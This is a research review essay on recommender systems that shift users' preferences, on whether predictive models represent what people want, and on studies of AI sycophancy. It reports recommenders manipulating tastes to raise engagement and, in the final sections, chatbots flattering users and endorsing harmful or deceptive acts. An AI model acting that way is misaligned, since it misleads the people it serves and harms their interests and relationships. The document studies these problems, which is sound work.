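The example assumes the user puts up with five dull sessions and doesn't resist the change. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) show in a theoretical model that users can limit the drift in their opinions by clicking less when they notice it.

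### Forecasting a shift

A company would ideally find out how a recommender affects people before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this using ordinary logs of what users saw and chose.

The first step is to learn how preferences change. A neural network estimates a user's preferences at the next step from their history. An assumed rule, the noisy rationality used in inverse reinforcement learning, turns this estimate into a prediction of what the user will choose from the next list. Training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the logged choices.

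The second step is to simulate a recommender that no user has used yet. The program gets a list of items from the new recommender, uses the network to simulate the user's choice, adds both to the user's history, and repeats. Doing this for many users gives a forecast of how the recommender would change their tastes.

The third step is to judge the forecast. Carroll and colleagues pick a few "safe shifts" that they roughly trust, rather than trying to define a bad shift, and treat the area around them as a trust region that the recommender should not leave. One safe shift is for users to keep their initial preferences, and another is for their preferences to develop "naturally", ideally with access to all content and the ability to take it in. Since nobody can do that, the researchers instead use the preferences people would develop if a recommender chose items at random.

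How far a recommender has changed someone's preferences is measured by calculating how much engagement the items they chose would have earned under the safe preferences. If a recommender has shifted someone's interest from cooking to car crashes, crash videos will score well under their current preferences and badly under their initial ones. The penalised recommender is trained on the equally weighted sum of the scores under current, initial and natural preferences.

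Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could know. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and most began near 130°. The researchers made users' choices more predictable around two other directions, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users' tastes toward them. The table shows the average totals when the recommenders trained directly on these users.

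| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by shifting nearly everyone's tastes to the same point. These users' eventual choices had about zero value when judged by their initial preferences. The myopic recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less far.

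A real company would have to train and test its recommender on the learned model of users instead. When the researchers did this, the penalised recommender still did much better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. But the learned model put the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice its true value, so the worse system looked much safer than it was.

The penalised recommender was trained to maximise this sum, so we would expect it to score highest. The loss of engagement is more informative. Engagement falls from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight, though few companies would agree. They also acknowledge choosing a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences. The simulation therefore shows that the incentive can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so on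 real services.

### Shifts that people want

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that this kind of penalty ignores whether the user welcomes the change. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them, so as not to miss out on the food. The penalty would count against a recipe service that brought this about, because the service would move its user away from their initial tastes, and probably from the tastes they would get from random recipes. Ashton and Franklin argue that only a user's meta-preferences can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones.

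Meta-preferences are more complicated than a list of tastes someone would like to have. A person can feel guilty about enjoying a film without wanting to stop enjoying it. People also care how their tastes change. Someone who would gladly learn to like mushrooms by cooking them might resent a company that changed their taste without asking.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that before showing a user something likely to change their preferences, a service could describe the effect and get their consent, much as film ratings warn viewers. This would require a forecast of the effect, which Carroll and colleagues' model is meant to provide. The two proposals could therefore work together, with the model estimating the change and the user deciding whether it is welcome.

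Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might get around this by first changing the user's meta-preferences. They expect that to be harder because meta-preferences are more stable, but they don't know how much harder. A fast-food restaurant, for instance, can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. Asking for consent also has the usual problems of asking people what they want. For example, many users will press "yes" just to close the box.

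### Which preferences should judge the result

Suppose a system knew exactly what a person's preferences were and how each action would change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what it should then aim for. They start from the standard model of sequential decisions, a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function. Their Dynamic Reward MDP lets the reward function change too. It adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and an action can affect both the world and the person:

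T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The transition function gives the probability that action a, taken in state s when the person is in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′. The same event can have different values under different reward functions, and the model has no rule for choosing which function to use.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see it and values the first showing at −100. But that showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further showing at +100. If the system stops showing him the content, he returns to his original preferences.

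| Preferences used to judge | Best course for the system |
|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | Never show him conspiracy content |
| His current preferences at each step | Always show it, if the system counts at least three steps |
| His final preferences | Always show it, even if the system counts only one step |

If each step is scored by Bob's current preferences at that step, the gain at the second step cancels the loss of 100 at the first, and the gains from the third step on outweigh it. A long-horizon recommender counts clicks in roughly this way, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. If every step is scored by Bob's final preferences, the converted Bob approves of everything, including his own conversion.

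Using Bob's initial preferences gives the most sensible answer here, but only because he didn't start as a conspiracy theorist. If he had, the same rule would keep him one, and would convert him again if he ever lost interest. The rule can also lead a system to change someone's preferences. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that optimizes for this ambition will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it and values each further step at −10, but the system keeps him there because it still uses his initial preferences.

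Carroll and colleagues point out that people can reverse their judgement when the same numbers come with a different story. Bob's numbers would also fit a child who dreads her first violin lesson, then loves playing, and would lose interest if the lessons stopped. Most people would want the teacher to carry on. So even if we knew exactly how someone's preferences change, we would still have to work out which changes are good for them.

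They also prove a general version of the result about A and B, for cases where a person can be in one of two cognitive states and can't return from the second. A system that maximises current rewards over a long enough horizon will always move the person to the second state if it can get more reward per step on average there than it ever could in the first. The example meets this condition because 0.9 is more than 0.6.

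Shortening the horizon does not solve the problem, because some kinds of influence bring immediate reward. Clickbait gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with the service later. A recommender that optimises only for the next step will always choose it, while one that optimises over more steps can learn to avoid it. This is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims and find that each either allows influence most people would object to or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious lets a system act only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing. They suggest that designers in this situation should ask whether to build the system at all.

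Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, find this rule too conservative because they think influence on preferences is unavoidable and often good. They would instead let a system pursue a person's well-being within limits. One limit is that the person must not be too dissatisfied with how things went, judged by their final preferences. Bob the conspiracy theorist would be satisfied by that standard, so protecting him would require a separate limit on manipulation. Someone also has to decide how much dissatisfaction is too much.

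None of this fully answers the objection about mushrooms. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people in their model can't directly express a preference about how their preferences change. Allowing this would require a reward function that assigns a value to the change from one reward function to another.

### What happened to users of X

Researchers can't look up a real user's preferences as they can a simulated user's, so field experiments measure opinions and behaviour instead. In 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active users in the United States, asked which feed they had been using, and paid them to use a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks that summer. Among the 4,965 people who finished, some had to switch the algorithm on and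 others had to switch it off.

The table compares the people who switched with those who started on the same feed and stayed there. The differences are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues Republicans care about | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
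| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences for switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of those for switching it off are. People who switched it on became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on a combined measure of opinions about policy and current events. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

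To explain the difference, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that each of several hundred participants would see under each setting. Conservative posts made up about 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations, whose share was 11%, compared with 27% in the chronological feed.

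People who switched to the algorithmic feed started following more conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, so these activists' posts would still appear after the user switched the algorithm off. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had kept the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why switching the algorithm off changed nothing.

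The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't follow anyone who switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the two columns describe different people. Those who switched it on came from the 24% who had been using the chronological feed, which users have to choose deliberately, while those who switched it off had mostly been using the default. Differences in age, education and similar characteristics don't account for the contrast, but the researchers can't rule out other differences, such as how much people like to be in control.

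### The earlier results from Facebook and Instagram

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports two large experiments that moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes didn't change significantly.

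In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) left the algorithm on but reduced how much people saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts made up 36% of what the treated users saw, compared with 54% for the control group. Among 23,377 people, the reduction had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

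These findings conflict less with the X experiment than they seem to. Guess and colleagues switched the algorithm off for people who were used to it, and doing the same on X had no effect either. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but the significant effects on political opinions in the X experiment were between about 0.08 and 0.12, so similar effects on Facebook could have gone undetected. The studies also measured different outcomes. Party loyalty and dislike of opponents are hard to change in a few weeks, and the X experiment didn't change them either. People may be more open to persuasion about a war or a criminal case in the news.

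A chronological feed also only approximates what users would see if the algorithm didn't exist. Milli and colleagues note that algorithms affect what people write as well as what they read. If writers have learned that angry posts spread, chronological feeds will contain more angry posts too. Experiments that compare algorithmic and chronological feeds can't measure that effect.

### Whether training rewarded the change

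The X experiment is good evidence that a feed can change people's attitudes, on one platform in one summer. It doesn't show that training rewarded the algorithm for changing those attitudes. In the example with A and B, the recommender gains because the user's new tastes make them more engaged later. People on X became more engaged after switching the algorithm on, but posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average. The feed may therefore have been more engaging from the first day, before anyone's attitudes had changed.

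To show that training rewarded the change, researchers would need to find that people engaged more because their opinions had shifted, and that training credited the earlier recommendations with that increase. The Twitter algorithm that Milli and colleagues studied a few months before ranked tweets by predicted reactions to each one, which is closer to the myopic recommender. The change in opinions could then be a by-product of promoting whatever gets reactions, in which case shortening the horizon would not prevent it. Gauthier and colleagues add that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences.

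### Whether the system represents what it changes

A recommender that changes people's preferences may not represent those preferences. The recommender in the example could simply count the sessions of B it had served, predicting 0.3 until the count reached five and 0.9 after that. The count rises as a typical user's taste changes, so it represents taste in a very thin sense, but it would also reach five for a user who disliked every session.

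Real services store much more than this. Facebook has an internal program that scores each adult American user's political leaning from 0 to 1. Nyhan and colleagues used these scores to decide whose posts counted as like-minded. So a company can have an explicit estimate of a user's political attitude, though that doesn't show that its feed uses the estimate or is designed to change the attitude.

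A short-video service in China shows more clearly how a recommender uses what it has inferred about a user. The service represents each user with an embedding, a long list of numbers inferred from what they have watched and liked, and uses this to predict how they will react to each video. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a week in 2022 when the service tried to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it made a randomly chosen group of users more likely to see a short video in which a celebrity kindly told them to go to sleep. The boost accounted for at most one showing per user.

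Late-night use in the treated group rose by 14.75%. Overall use rose by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Anyone who looked only at this behaviour might conclude that the videos had given users a taste for celebrities.

Luo and colleagues think that many of these users already liked celebrity videos. The recommender had underestimated their interest, so it rarely showed them any and therefore collected little evidence that its estimate was too low. When people watched the campaign's reminders, the recommender raised its estimate of their interest and kept showing them more celebrity content after the boost had ended. On this account, the campaign had a lasting effect on the recommender but didn't change the users' tastes.

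Ashton and Franklin warn that it is hard to tell whether a recommender has learned about its users or changed them. The same difficulty applies to Luo and colleagues' explanation. They support it by tracing how the mix of videos in people's feeds changed, but they couldn't observe tastes directly, and some users may have acquired new tastes that week.

If their explanation is right, the recommender did represent something about what its users liked, and the campaign made that representation more accurate. But the recommender still represented only what users would watch. The company ran the campaign because it thought staying up late was bad for users, and the more accurate representation kept them up later.

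## Does predicting human text require a model of what people want?

The short-video service's viewing log did not record which users regretted staying up, but people write about such regrets. A base model learns to predict what they write, so it may need to represent what people want in a way that a recommender does not.

### The argument from compression

A better predictor of text is also a better compressor. A program can store a text in less space by giving short codes to tokens to which a model assigns high probability and long codes to the others. A token with probability p needs about −log₂ p bits. Apart from the choice of unit, this is the same penalty that training reduces in a base model.

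Suppose a woman begins a letter to her aunt by recalling her promise to her dying brother that she would finish a marathon. Later she writes that the doctor has told her to rest her knee, but the marathon is on Sunday and she has decided to "run". A model that doesn't use the rest of the letter might give "run" a probability of 40%, for a loss of 1.32 bits. A model that represents how much she wants to keep the promise might give it 80%, for a loss of 0.32 bits, which is one bit less.

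The general argument has three premises:

1. People write text, and their goals affect what they write.
2. The best way to predict or compress the text makes use of those goals.
3. With enough data and computing power, training finds the best way.

If all of these are true, a sufficiently well-trained base model represents what people want. It may also have to represent something about what is good for them. For example, the runner may write two months later that she can't climb the stairs and wishes she had listened. Knowing which decisions people come to regret helps to predict that letter, and knowing what people regard as good advice helps to predict the aunt's reply.

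The goals that most affect what people write are the ones they have in writing it. The best guess at the next line of an old cigarette advertisement depends on the company's wish to sell cigarettes, and the next line of a complaint may depend on the customer's wish for a refund. A model could represent such goals in detail without representing what would be good for the writer or the reader.

The claim about training is harder to assess. If a case like the runner's came up once in 10,000 tokens, tracking her wishes would save only a ten-thousandth of a bit per token on average. But over a trillion tokens that adds up to 100 million bits, so a network has plenty to gain from representing people's goals. However, training improves a network by small adjustments, and nothing guarantees that these will lead to the best predictor.

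### Values as a natural abstraction

The best predictor might not use goals at all. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines a model that simulates every molecule in some people. It could predict everything they did or wrote, and their values would be somewhere in the simulation, just as they are in the people. But nobody could read those values off the simulation without knowing which patterns of molecules amount to valuing something. Wentworth calls this the problem of pointing to values, and thinks it is harder than learning them.

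The same could be said of trees, since a simulation of every molecule in a forest doesn't label the trees. Yet some real networks that learned only to predict contain a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and discards the rest. An oak's general structure, unlike the exact positions of its molecules, is very useful for predicting what another oak is like. A real computer can't track every molecule, so it needs summaries like this to predict well. This suggests a more modest premise, that the best predictor a real computer can run makes use of people's goals.

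On this view, values are to people roughly what branching patterns are to trees. Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values.

This may be too optimistic about values in particular. The most useful summary for predicting people would cover everything that drives their behaviour, including cravings, habits and fear of embarrassment. A shopkeeper predicting what a customer will buy needs to know about the customer's weakness for Doritos at least as much as their resolution to eat fewer. The natural abstraction might therefore be a person's motives, without distinguishing the ones they endorse from the ones they regret. That distinction is more useful for predicting text, because people often make it themselves when they write about their lives.

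Even if a base model represents values, later training has to make use of that representation. Wentworth describes how this could happen partly by luck. Ratings are a rough guide to what people value, but if they are good enough, the easiest way for a system to score well may be to use the representation of values it already has. If the ratings contain too much information about how raters judge, the system will do better by predicting the raters, including their mistakes. There may be no ratings that are good enough to point to values without also containing too much information about the raters. He gave this route a 10–20% chance of working if the representation exists, and about 10% overall.

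### Caring about things one cannot see

Wentworth's other essay on the subject, *The Pointers Problem* (2020), shows that pointing to values would be hard even for an ideally rational person. Suppose an AI system shows someone pictures of two worlds and asks which is better. One world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, so the person ranks the two about equally. If other pictures show mass graves and the person ranks those worlds lower, the system may conclude that people dislike seeing genocide in the news.

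People care about what actually happens, but their choices depend on what they think is happening. Someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is alive and happy, but if they will never find out and can do nothing about it, none of their choices will show how much they care. Some people also care about things that may not exist, such as the happiness of ghosts. A system with an accurate model of the world would have no ghosts to make happy, and adopting the person's beliefs would make its predictions worse.

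*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) adds that a perfect model of a person would not solve this. If a system used the model to search for the options the person would rate highest, it would find options that look good but may not be good.

Text has the same limitation. What the runner writes on Friday depends on what she believes about her knee, and the state of her cartilage makes no difference until the knee starts to hurt. A model of her beliefs and wishes is enough to predict Friday's letter. Knowledge about knees helps only in predicting later letters, which many people never write.

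### Accurate orbits without gravity

Researchers can test whether training finds the underlying causes of its data in cases where they already know the causes. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on two masses and the distance r between them:

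F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

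The researchers then trained the network a little further to output the force on a planet instead of its position. This should have been easy if the network already relied on something like forces. But its answers were poor, and the formulas that best summarised them made no physical sense. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one body's mass, and didn't include distance. Each new sample of solar systems produced a different formula. When the researchers gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

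Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. A transformer trained only on the moves of 20 million games, not the board, almost always predicted a legal next move. But when the researchers trained such networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves. They had apparently kept enough information about the board to predict the next move. They had still learned something useful, since the transformer could then learn to identify which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

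A later study, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), shows that the failure with orbits depended partly on how the network received its data. The original network had to learn 7,000 separate tokens for each coordinate, with no indication of which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. It never acquired an accurate map of space, so it could hardly have worked out distances. Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that it would learn to cope with its own small errors.

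What this network learned depended on how many past positions it could use. The measurements came from probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal numbers.

| Past positions available | R² for reading forces | R² for reading the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network computed something very close to Newton's forces when it had only two positions to work from. With a hundred, it fitted an ellipse to the path and continued the curve. This made its predictions more accurate, because a long record smooths out noise, even though the network made less use of the underlying law.

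A model that has only a few facts about someone may have to predict their behaviour by reasoning from what people generally want, but with years of their shopping records, it might do better by continuing the pattern.

The argument from compression is stronger for text than for orbits. People talk about what they want, whereas orbital data contains no mention of gravity, so a model can't predict an argument about whether somebody really wants to stop smoking without tracking wants in some form. Text also covers so many situations that storing a separate rule of thumb for each would take a great deal of space.

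But a model can learn to talk about something without using that knowledge in other tasks. Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, then asked for the force at the rest. The models had learned from a great deal of writing about physics, but most of their answers were poor. The test was small, the models weren't told that the numbers were forces, and newer models may well do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that writes sensibly about regret will use the same knowledge when it predicts what somebody will buy.

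### Ten million choices

Psychology experiments provide a more direct test, because they record what people did. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduce Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further trained on 160 psychology experiments written out in words. The data contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. In one experiment, participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens and earn points when the trees grow well. Training penalised only wrong predictions of people's choices, not of the instructions.

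On people whose data the researchers had held back, Centaur's average penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised psychological models and 0.58 for the original Llama. These penalties are roughly equivalent to giving each person's actual choice a probability of 64%, 57% and 56%, respectively. Centaur also made better predictions than Llama in experiments with a new story, an extra option or a new subject, such as logical reasoning.

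Critics doubt that this tells us much about the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur leads towards a "unified model of behavior *sans* cognition". A serious theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. Centaur includes no proposed mechanism that would rule this out, so Orr and colleagues expect it could learn the pattern if the data contained it. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) similarly argues that predicting behaviour does not amount to explaining it, and that simple changes to an experiment make Centaur behave in very implausible ways.

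Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four experiments or replaced them with an order always to press J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did in all four experiments, and in two of them it did so even when given only the list of earlier choices. It predicted choices best with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent, but Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns and does not truly understand the tasks.

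The false order to press J is weak evidence for that conclusion. Centaur is meant to predict what people do, and the record showed them pressing other keys after the order. A human observer would also have concluded that the participants were ignoring it. The lists containing only people's choices are stronger evidence, because they show that knowing people's tendency to repeat or alternate can be enough to predict their choices better than a theory of how they decide.

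Training on millions of choices may not be necessary for some of the results. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models a description of one well-known experiment and found that these models could fit people's choices about as well as Centaur. They warn against the "ascription fallacy" of assuming that a system works as people do because it produces the same results.

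The disagreement with Binz and colleagues is smaller than it first appears, because they say the next step is to turn Centaur into a theory. In their example, people choose between two products using experts' ratings. Another language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted and this rule did not, and found that people sometimes follow the best expert even when the other product has more positive ratings. They changed the rule to a weighted mixture of the two strategies, which fitted the choices as well as Centaur and was still easy to understand. A predictor can therefore help people find an explanation even if it doesn't contain one in a usable form.

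Centaur is less informative about what people want than about how they make decisions, because participants in many of these experiments are given a goal, usually to earn points. A model can learn how people pursue points without learning what they would pursue if they chose their own goals. Binz and colleagues also acknowledge that the data contain little about each participant's age, personality or circumstances, so Centaur has little information from which to infer how people's aims differ.

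### Describing people and winning their approval

Most people use language models that have been through post-training, which rewards answers that raters approve of. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) investigate how this affects a model's ability to predict people. They compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in games played over several rounds. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to divide some money, which loses value as they bargain. In another, a seller who profits from every sale tells a buyer whether a product is good.

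The researchers gave each model the record of a game up to a decision, then measured how closely its probabilities for the possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject", matched what people did. The table shows the number of pairs in which each version predicted better, leaving out pairs whose predictions were too poor or unreliable to compare.

| Decisions | Base version better | Post-trained version better |
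|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation over a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated games of cooperation and coordination | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In games with several rounds, the base versions won 213 comparisons and lost 22. The post-trained versions did better when people played a game only once or chose between lotteries, and also in the first round of the longer games. In bargaining, for example, the post-trained versions won the first round by 61 to 32, then lost the later rounds by 82 to 4.

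Shapira and colleagues explain this by what raters approve of. In theory, the kind of post-training that rewards approval while penalising drift from the base model changes the probability of each response x like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r(x) / β)

Here r(x) is the response's reward, and β sets how strongly training penalises drift. Suppose a base model gives a 40% chance that a player will accept a stingy offer and a 60% chance that they will angrily reject it. If raters prefer the gracious response and give it one more point of reward, and β is 1, the predicted chance of acceptance rises to about 64%. Real players haven't become more forgiving, so the prediction is now worse. In a first round or a one-shot game, players have nothing to retaliate against yet, and they behave more as theories of sensible play recommend.

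This explanation combines two different norms. Shapira and colleagues show that in one-shot games, post-trained models come closer to the Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which most raters would not call cooperative. Textbooks also discuss one-shot games at length, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that post-training may simply reinforce textbook answers.

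The models made each prediction in a single step, with no chance to reason first. The post-trained models did no better when the researchers explicitly asked them to predict what a human would do, but they might have if they could have worked through the players' history. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training changes which behaviour a model expresses and leaves its knowledge intact, because a model that had lost its knowledge would not have won at predicting one-shot games. This rules out a general loss of knowledge, but the model could still have lost knowledge about grudges in particular.

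The comparison is good evidence that the answers people approve of can differ from accurate descriptions of what people do. A model that tells the runner to rest her knee may give better advice than one that expects her to run, but be worse at predicting whether she will run on Sunday. But the study didn't measure whether anyone was better off from using the post-trained models, and it didn't look for a representation of people's interests in either the base or the post-trained models. A base model may predict retaliation because it tracks what angry people want, or because it has learned that a rejected offer often follows an insulting one. A post-trained model may favour cooperation because it represents what is good for the players, or only because raters liked cooperative answers.

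### What people say is good for them

A model trained only on medical writing from 1700 would learn that bleeding helps a fever. It could predict physicians' advice perfectly, and if someone described their symptoms, it would continue with instructions for opening a vein. It would represent what people said was good for patients, which was often bad for them. The same writing would record who recovered and who died, so a model that learned to predict those outcomes might represent something the physicians had missed. But it would still have to recommend bleeding when predicting what a physician would write.

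Modern text has more evidence about outcomes, including people's accounts of how a divorce, a move or a diet turned out. A model that reads millions of these accounts could learn which decisions people tend to regret, perhaps better than those people knew when they decided. The accounts are a biased sample, since contented people may have little reason to write. Regret is also only a person's later judgement, and the runner might still be glad she kept her promise despite her bad knee.

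People also disagree about what is good for someone. The doctor wants the runner to protect her knee, her aunt thinks she should forgive herself for breaking a promise, and her running club thinks she will never forgive herself if she stays at home. A model of text needs to represent all of these opinions to predict what each person would write. It doesn't need to decide who is right unless that affects what someone writes later. Its representation of the runner's interests may therefore be one opinion among several, with nothing to mark it as correct, so the pointing problem arises even for a model that understands everybody involved.

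Even a model that can identify what is usually good for people might not identify what is good for this runner, because another woman could write the same letter and mind missing the race far less. The model may do better if the runner writes more or answers its questions, but base training rewards it for predicting what the writer of the text would have asked, rather than for producing questions that would help the runner.

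## Do people approve of AI answers that serve them badly?

A developer who rewards a model for answers people approve of will serve them well if they approve of the answers that are best for them. But the runner might thank a chatbot more warmly for saying that her knee will probably hold than for telling her to rest it. To find out whether approval misleads in this way, researchers need to measure both how much people like an answer and how it affects them. Most of this research is about sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when correction or qualification is called for.

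### Advice about quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies side with the person asking for advice. They gave the models 3,027 advice questions and had another language model judge whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. Answers that took no clear side didn't count. Human answers endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models did so 49% more often on average. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because the paper charts each model's distance from the human 39%. If so, the models endorsed the action about 88% of the time.

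Agreeing with people who ask for advice is often right, so Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had voted that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of 6,560 statements about deception, self-harm and other harmful behaviour, such as a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto paperwork.

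The models rarely said outright that a user was right. A Stanford account of the research (2026) describes a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that this behaviour, though unconventional, seemed "to stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

People flatter one another too. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected in a letter to *Science* that highly rated online comments may be a poor guide to how people respond in real life (Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng and colleagues agree in their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that any single human baseline is imperfect. They add that judgements from paid online workers gave similar results, and that users often take a chatbot for a neutral outsider. A close friend might well be as indulgent as the models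 were, but the indulgence could still do harm.

Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophancy affects people in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, each participant talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own life, and the researchers chose at random whether the chatbot would take their side. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after a sycophantic reply than after a disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

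| Rating | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
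| Likelihood of coming back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

For real conflicts, these figures mean that people were about 25% more convinced they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends. Participants also wrote letters to the other person. After disapproving replies, 75% of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic replies.

The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies, and a warm, chatty style changed people's judgement of the quarrel no more than a neutral one. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its flattery influenced them just as much. The effect was larger among those who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often used words like "fair" and "honest"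 for models that were only echoing them.

### Whether making amends is good for the user

These experiments did not measure whether participants ended up better or worse off. Two of the ratings, how right participants thought they were and how willing they were to make amends, are proxies for their interests.

These are reasonable proxies in the imagined quarrels. The forum had judged that the person was in the wrong, so anyone who trusts the forum will think the sycophantic replies gave people a false belief about their own behaviour. The real conflicts had no such verdict. The disapproving chatbot disapproved of the user's behaviour regardless of who was at fault, so it may have persuaded some people to apologise to a partner who had been bullying them. Making amends also benefits the other person, and sometimes leaves the user worse off. The ratings record what people intended to do just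 after a conversation, and they may have felt differently a week later.

People who got sycophantic replies were also less likely to be told how the other person might see things. Someone deciding whether to apologise would usually want to know that, so the replies probably moved people further from what they would choose on reflection, even if some of those people had nothing to apologise for.

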